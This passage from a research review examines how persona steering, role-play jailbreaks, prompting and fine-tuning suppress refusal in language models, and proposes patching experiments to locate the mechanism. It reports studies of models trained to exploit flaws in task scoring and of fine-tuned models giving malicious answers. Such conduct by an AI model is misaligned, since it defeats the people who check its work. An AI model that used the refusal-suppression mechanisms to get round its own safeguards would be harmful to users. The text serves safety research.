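Late addition acts after the steering has taken effect, so it should help under either explanation. But one result supports the idea that information about harm survives the steering. The same late additions reversed 43% to 103% of the drop in refusals of harmful requests, yet neither model refused any of 50 harmless questions. Since the addition was the same for both kinds of request, something in the late layers must still have distinguished them. Either a blocked or a weakened refusal signal would do this. The test was also easy, because the harmless questions, such as the capital of France, were very far from anything a model would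 refuse.

### Answers that were neither refusals nor harmful

Steering lowered Llama's refusal rate by 95.8 points, but the share of answers that Zhong and Li classed as harmful rose by only 41.2 points, from 1.0% to 42.2%. Another 56.2% of the steered answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li label these "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic.

The "degenerate" label may be wrong for many of these answers. Unsteered Qwen also had 25.9% of its answers in this category, and an ordinary chat model is unlikely to write nonsense in reply to a quarter of requests. The refusal detector searched the first 500 characters for a fixed list of phrases such as "I cannot", so an answer that turned to safe general advice without using one of them would count as degenerate. The steered models also stayed coherent on all 50 harmless questions.

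If most of the 56% were safe answers, steering changed how Llama declined more than whether it declined, and the fall in the refusal rate greatly overstates the loss of safety. If most were incoherent, general disruption would explain much of the fall. Reading a sample would show which is closer to the truth. It would also help interpret the removal results, since removal at layer 20 brought the share of such answers back down to 1.6%.

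### Is the compliant direction a persona?

The compliant direction, which Zhong and Li describe as identity-level, came from instructions about how to answer. Eight instructions called for complete and direct answers, and some explicitly ruled out refusing. The eight opposing instructions told the model to withhold information, deflect questions or refuse. A few mentioned a role, such as an expert, but the two sets differed consistently in whether the model should answer, so the direction may encode a policy on refusal more than a character.

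The compliant direction could be the reverse of refusing on instruction, rather than of refusing harmful requests. Its small cosines with the standard refusal direction, −0.18 and −0.28, would then be unsurprising. The standard direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, whereas these instructions ask the model to refuse whatever the request is. Wang and colleagues' directions for harmful requests had little effect on refusals of that kind.

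The paper contains better candidates for a persona direction than the compliant direction. Zhong and Li extracted directions for eight other traits in opposing pairs, such as hostile and patient, or callous and supportive, but didn't use them in the safety experiments. Steering towards opposite traits changed the tone of the answers in roughly opposite ways, which suggests they capture real differences in manner. The researchers also calculated the main component shared by 88 traits, which had a cosine of about 0.52 with the Assistant Axis, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the compliant direction. If steering along these directions also suppressed refusal, and late removal restored it, the case for a persona gate would be much stronger.

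### The components that carry refusal steering

Zhong and Li located an effect by layer but did not identify the parts of each layer that produce it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha looked for those parts in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered with refusal vectors instead of trait vectors. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, then replaced parts of the steered run with the corresponding values from the unsteered run.

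An attention head computes a value for each earlier token, which is the content it copies, and a weight, which sets how much of that content it copies. Freezing all the attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by an average of only 8.8 percentage points. Freezing the values reduced it by 64 points, and removing the steering vector from the input to the MLPs reduced it by 45. Refusal steering therefore acts mainly by changing the values and the MLP inputs, and hardly at all by changing the attention weights.

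This partly follows from adding the same vector to every token. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $W$ converts activations into copied content, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(h_j + \alpha v)\,W = \sum_j A_{ij}\,h_j W + \alpha v W$$

because the weights add up to 1. The last term is the same wherever the head looks. A persona prompt puts information in particular tokens, so changes in attention could matter much more there.

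About a tenth of the connections between components from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. In two of the models, the researchers compared refusal vectors from three methods. The important connections for one vector worked almost as well for the others, even though the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

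Zhong and Li infer from a cosine of −0.18 that the compliant and refusal directions work through separate mechanisms. But a cosine that small can't show this if two vectors with a cosine of 0.10 can control refusal through nearly the same connections.

Cheng and his coauthors also translated into words the content that steering made individual attention heads copy. In one model, a head consistently produced words close in meaning to "forbidden", even for some steering vectors that had no recognisable meaning when translated directly. Later layers can evidently turn a vector with no obvious link to refusal into content about refusal or harm, which is how Li and Kasneci's ablated vectors might still have done damage.

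All of these vectors came from methods meant to control refusal, so we don't yet know whether trait vectors use the same connections. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to the compliant vector. If it acted through the same connections as refusal vectors, there would be little reason to regard it as a separate gate. If it used different connections, that would support Zhong and Li's view.

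### Patching between role-play and plain prompts

Chowdhury and colleagues patched activations between runs with and without a role-play jailbreak, and their detailed results come from the same Llama model that Zhong and Li used. They edited only the few tokens that introduce the model's answer. Adding back the difference between harmful and harmless requests that role-play had removed worked best at layer 10 or 11, far earlier than layer 20. (The two papers may number layers slightly differently.)

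They then copied the output of one attention or MLP module at a time from the plain run into the role-play run. Across 128 requests, copying the attention output at layer 12 raised refusal by 48.4 points, and copying the MLP output at layer 13 raised it by 28.9. At layers 27 and 28, no copy changed refusal by more than about 3 points.

These results suggest that role-play interferes with refusal in the middle layers, where the refusal signal normally forms. They contradict Zhong and Li's result less directly than it might seem, because neither study fully tested the layers where the other found its effect. Zhong and Li's vector couldn't act before layer 20, and Chowdhury and colleagues didn't copy individual parts at layers 16 to 26. A persona might well affect refusal at both sets of layers.

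On 258 further requests, the researchers also copied the outputs of a group of three attention heads at layer 15 from a prompt without the fictional scenario into the same prompt with it. This raised refusal by 62.8 points on harmful requests and by only 0.4 on harmless ones. But over half of the answers to the harmless requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the edit, so the small increase there is weak evidence that the edit preserves useful behaviour.

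The persona text itself had little effect in these tests. It raised harmful compliance only from about 72% to 82%, which left little lost refusal to restore. When the researchers ran the full role-play prompt and copied in outputs from a run without the persona, refusal rose by at most 2.7 points at the three places they tested. Copying an MLP output at layer 15 in the other direction, from the run with the persona into the run without it, lowered refusal by 12.4 points. The persona text therefore seems to affect the middle layers in a way that can weaken refusal.

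A prompted persona may also be harder to remove than a steering vector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that suppressing a role-play direction left most harmful compliance in place, and suggests that this is because the model rebuilds the persona from the prompt as it writes each token. Zhong and Li added their persona only as a vector, so they could remove all of it at once.

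### A test that patches each stage

A cleaner test would compare a default run with a persona run on the same request and restore one stage at a time. The persona would have to affect every stage, so it should come from a system prompt or from steering that starts in the first layers. If the test uses a system prompt, the default run's prompt should have the same number of tokens so that positions match across the two runs.

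Copying the whole residual stream at every token would be uninformative. Past the last steered layer, it would make the rest of the computation identical to the default run, so refusal would return wherever the researchers copied. They should instead restore the projection on one direction $u$ of length 1 and leave everything else as the persona made it:

$$h_{\text{persona}} \leftarrow h_{\text{persona}} + \big(h_{\text{default}} \cdot u - h_{\text{persona}} \cdot u\big)\,u$$

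If the projection on $u$ is 6 in the default run and 2 in the persona run, the patch adds 4 units of $u$. The test would then have three steps:

1. Restore the harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request, in the early and middle layers, to test the recognition view.
2. Restore the refusal direction in the middle layers, at the tokens between the request and the answer. If refusal returns here but not in the first step, the model recognised the harm but the persona kept the refusal signal from forming properly.
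3. If the model still doesn't refuse with both projections at their default values, copy the outputs of late attention heads and MLPs from the default run. If refusal returns, the persona had blocked its expression.

Researchers should also patch in the opposite direction, from the persona run into the default run, to see which changes are enough to remove refusal. The two kinds of patching may give different answers. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, patching a single token position was enough to make the model give an answer it had withheld, but restoring a coherent refusal required patches across many positions. A patch at one token may therefore fail to restore refusal even at the right layer.

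Nobody appears to have run this full test on refusal with a personality trait, although several studies have used parts of the method:

- *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) patches between prompts that differ only in the persona they name, and measures whether the model answers questions correctly.
- *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) patches from a capable search assistant to an unreliable one, and measures how well the model judges relevance.
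- *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) patches activations from an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B into one trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored. Patching the middle layers, roughly 11 to 19 of 36, reduced this behaviour, while patching earlier or later layers left it intact.

Chowdhury and colleagues come closest because they measure refusal. But they study whole role-play jailbreaks and patch only the tokens just before the answer, so they can't test whether restoring recognition at the request would bring refusal back.

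Zhong and Li could start by using their existing set-up to measure the projection on the refusal direction at each layer after 20, with and without the compliant vector. Their conclusion depends on this measurement, but their paper doesn't report it. If the vector stopped Llama from refusing without changing the projection, the model would still be forming the refusal signal but failing to express it, as they claim. If the projection fell, the vector would be weakening the signal, and direct overlap could again explain the result.

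## Do the findings hold for prompted and trained personas?

Most of the causal experiments add a vector to the activations of an otherwise unchanged model. But people who want a model with a personality usually write a system prompt or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples). If steering weakens refusal in a way that prompting and fine-tuning don't, the cosine and ablation results are evidence more about steering vectors than about personas.

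### The same personas, prompted and steered

*Persona Non Grata* directly compares steering with prompting by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same personas both ways, using a system prompt of about 50 words for the prompted version. With the conscientious and agreeable persona, 81.8% of answers were unsafe under steering and 3.7% under prompting, about the same as with a neutral prompt (3.3%). The gap appeared in all eight areas of harm. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed a similar gap, with 60.0% unsafe answers under strong steering and 6.3% under prompting.

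The single-trait personas test the overlap view better. In the table, $O$ is again half the difference between the high and low ends of a trait, in percentage points, so a positive value means the high end does more damage. The $O$ values and the correlations below are calculated from the paper's published figures.

| Trait | End that opposes refusal | High end, prompted | Low end, prompted | $O$, prompted | $O$, steered |
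|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | High | 10.5% | 10.8% | 0 | +20 |
| Conscientiousness | High | 5.4% | 41.4% | −18 | +24 |
| Extraversion | High (barely) | 5.6% | 20.9% | −8 | −7 |
| Agreeableness | High | 2.7% | 11.3% | −4 | +14 |
| Neuroticism | Low | 31.3% | 5.9% | +13 | −27 |

With prompts, none of the five traits is more harmful at the end that opposes refusal. The correlation between $O$ and the cosine with the refusal direction is +0.86, compared with −0.97 under steering. Five traits are too few to establish a positive correlation (the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.99), but they make unlikely the strong negative correlation we would expect if the overlap view were right.

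Extraversion has almost no overlap with refusal, and it is the only trait for which the two methods clearly agree. We would expect this if steering combined the effect of a trait's meaning with a separate effect of its overlap with refusal, but one trait is weak evidence.

The overlap and self-concept views lead to conflicting predictions about conscientiousness. The prompted results fit the self-concept view and the steered results fit the overlap view, so each view may be roughly right for one method of creating the persona.

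Across all 24 personas, the rank correlation between the prompted and steered rates was −0.37 in Llama and +0.24 in Gemma-3-27B. Neither differs reliably from zero, so these results don't show that prompting and steering have opposite effects in general. The ranking of prompted personas was much more stable across models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between each pair of the four models tested.

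### Was the steered persona just stronger?

Steering might do more damage because it produces a stronger version of the persona. To check this, the researchers put 50 everyday questions to Llama under each method, and another model rated every answer on the Big Five traits from −2 to 2. The single steering strength that best matched the prompts across three personas was the one already used in the main experiment.

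The match was only approximate. The ratings differed by 0.41 for the conscientious and agreeable persona, and by 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two. Steering at three quarters of the normal strength would have reduced the largest gap slightly, to 0.33. The paper gives only the size of each gap, so we can't tell whether the traits were stronger with steering or with the prompt.

Still, a gap of 0.41 on a four-point scale seems too small to explain a rise from 4% to 82%. The reversed ranking also doesn't depend on steering being more harmful overall. It was clearest under weak steering, and at a quarter of the normal strength, the five personas in the strength test averaged fewer unsafe answers when steered (11.3%) than when prompted (21.1%).

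Two personas that sound equally strong in everyday conversation may change a model's activations by very different amounts. The researchers found that steering moved activations three to five times as far from their normal values as prompting did.

### How similar are the activations?

In that comparison, the researchers also measured the cosine between prompted and steered activations, which fell to between 0.13 and 0.20 at layers 21 to 23. They then tried a second kind of prompt that added sample conversations to the persona description, and the average cosine between the two kinds of prompt was 0.83 to 0.92. They conclude that prompting and steering work through different pathways.

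The low cosines come from three single-trait personas (low conscientiousness, high agreeableness and high neuroticism), apparently with 20 requests each. The conscientious and agreeable persona was not among them. The researchers used four times the normal steering strength in some activation analyses, possibly including this one.

A bigger problem is that they compared whole activations. Let $b$ be the activation without a persona, and $p$ and $s$ the changes that prompting and steering make to it. The paper reports the first of these cosines, but the second would tell us whether both methods push the model in the same direction:

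$$\cos(b + p,\; b + s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(p, s)$$

The cosine between $b + p$ and $b + s$ can be low even when the cosine between $p$ and $s$ is 1. Suppose that $b$ has length 10, $p$ has length 1 and $s$ has length 40, with $p$ and $s$ pointing the same way, perpendicular to $b$. The cosine between $b + p$ and $b + s$ is then 0.34.

The reported distances suggest that prompting and steering change the activations in different directions, though the two changes may share a component. At layer 24, steering moved the activations by about 40 units and prompting by about 10. The prompted and steered activations would be 30 units apart if both changes pointed the same way, and about 41 if the changes were perpendicular. The reported distances for the three personas are 35, 37 and 41. These are rounded averages, so the conclusion is only rough.

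Similar activations don't guarantee similar refusal. Prompts with a plain description and prompts with sample conversations produced much the same activations, but compliance with harmful requests averaged 17.3% with the description and 5.9% with the conversations.

The overlap view can therefore still be right about steering, but it doesn't explain which prompted personas are dangerous. A prompt might push slightly against refusal along the trait direction while something else in the prompt has a larger effect. To find out, researchers could measure the change that a persona prompt makes on the same harmful requests,

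$$\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{persona prompt}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral prompt}}$$

and project it on both the trait direction and the refusal direction. If prompted conscientiousness moves the activations along the trait direction without lowering the refusal signal, another part of the prompt's effect must be compensating. If it hardly moves them along the trait direction at all, the steering vector is a poor model of the prompted trait.

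Zhong and Li's removal experiment also needs repeating with a prompted persona, to see whether refusal still returns when the prompt remains in the model's context.

### Does training move a model along trait directions?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can alter what every layer computes. Chen and colleagues connected such changes to trait directions in *Persona Vectors*. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, summarise their finding as showing that shifts in activations towards a persona direction can predict changes in behaviour. For a trait direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1, the shift is

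$$\Delta_v = \big(\bar{h}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \hat{v}$$

This is a good reason to think that trait directions are relevant to training, but it concerns how strongly the model shows the trait, not whether refusal weakened or the refusal direction changed.

Most of the other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small weight update at one middle layer caused broad misalignment, and that steering also had its largest effect at that layer. Training and steering may therefore act on similar representations of misbehaviour. But broad misalignment isn't the same as answering harmful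 requests that the model used to refuse.

### Misalignment without refusal training

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) shows why this difference matters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance, then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

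"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features had become most active after training made models misaligned. One of them was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. This is strong evidence that training can act through a persona the model already represents.

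However, Wang and colleagues repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This model became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Since it had little or no refusal to lose, its misalignment can't have come from weaker refusal. The toxic persona feature might also weaken refusal, but the main experiments don't measure how often the model complies with a standard set of harmful requests, and they don't compare the feature with the refusal direction.

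The results differed when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewarded bad answers instead of supplying them as examples. Reasoning models without safety training became more misaligned than ordinary ones. Refusal training may offer some protection here, though they suggest instead that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports that fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Repeating this experiment while measuring refusal would show whether refusal and alignment recover together.

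### Features for refusal and assistant identity

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on refusal. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained other copies on good advice in the same area. Comparing the two versions cancels out changes that any fine-tuning on that subject would cause. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of the test questions, while those trained on good advice gave almost none.

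In all four models, training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in the Llama model trained on harmful medical advice. This fits the self-concept view. Random features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, which counts against general disruption as the cause.

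Weaker activity in a "refusal" feature doesn't show that the model refuses less. The researchers sorted the features by hand, using mostly automatic descriptions, and measured the features' activity on the same 44 questions, most of which aren't harmful requests. They also didn't compare the features with the standard refusal direction, so we don't know whether adding or removing them would control refusal.

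Vetter and colleagues' results also suggest that steering shouldn't be treated as a model of training, because adding a direction can produce a behaviour even if training didn't produce it through that direction. How much a feature changed during training didn't predict how much misalignment it caused when they steered with it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment didn't reliably correct the trained models.

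### Layers matter differently in training

Mukherjee and colleagues found another difference between the two methods. They trained five models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed roughly a straight line after a probit transform, which converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

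A larger $\beta$ means the behaviour spreads more as the model learns it. For spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, $\beta$ was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself advice that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the early layers trained and 26% with the late ones.

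For unsafe advice, $\beta$ generally fell as the trained layers moved deeper into the model. Steering didn't reproduce this pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, the only model tested this way. Steering at middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and $\beta$ had no consistent trend with depth, although the estimates were noisy. For sycophancy, the depth of the trained layers made little difference.

These experiments measured unsafe advice and sycophancy, not refusal, but they are still a reason for caution about applying Zhong and Li's late gate to trained personas. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, so a trained persona could take effect in an earlier layer than their steering vector did.

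### Does the refusal direction still work after persona training?

Ordinary fine-tuning can move the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that during general instruction training, the direction drifted in all three models tested, most sharply in the early stages. A change in the refusal direction after persona training would therefore not show that the persona caused it.

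*RefusalGuard* (2026) separates two changes that could both weaken refusal. Training may move the activations for harmful requests away from the original refusal directions, or it may change the directions themselves. For the second, the paper compares $k$ directions before training, $B_0$, with $k$ directions afterwards, $B_t$:

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

The last term measures the total alignment between the two sets of directions. With one direction in each set, drift is 1 minus the absolute cosine between the old and new directions, so it is 0 if the direction is unchanged and 1 if the two are perpendicular.

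Neither measurement shows whether a direction still controls refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of mixing earlier examples back into training, also tests this. At successive stages, the researchers extract the refusal direction again, compare it with the original, and ablate the new direction from the activations to see how far refusal falls.

A brief search of the literature found no study that does this after training a personality trait. The comparison would need five steps:

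1. Train two copies of a model on the same harmless questions, one with answers that show the trait and one with neutral answers. Neither set should contain refusals.
2. Measure harmful compliance in both copies, and the projection of harmful and harmless requests on the original refusal direction.
3. Extract the refusal direction again in each copy and compare it with the original. Repeating the extraction on random halves of the requests would show how much the cosine varies by chance. Activations may also have grown during training, so the researchers should divide the length of each direction by the average activation length, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) does when comparing training methods.
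4. Add the old and new directions to harmless requests, and ablate each from the activations on harmful ones, to see which still controls refusal.
5. Remove the trait direction from the activations of the persona-trained copy, with random directions as a control, and check whether refusal returns.

As with steering, if the refusal direction is unchanged, a lower projection on it would suggest a weaker refusal signal, and a normal projection would suggest that the signal is present but doesn't lead to refusal. If only the trained model's new direction controls refusal, cosines measured in the original model no longer describe the trained one. If neither the original nor the new direction can cause refusal, training may have damaged the refusal mechanism.

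The ablation in step 4 will reveal little if the trained model already answers nearly every harmful request, because refusal can't fall much further. Researchers should therefore stop training while the model still refuses a reasonable share of these requests, or rely more on whether adding the direction restores refusal.
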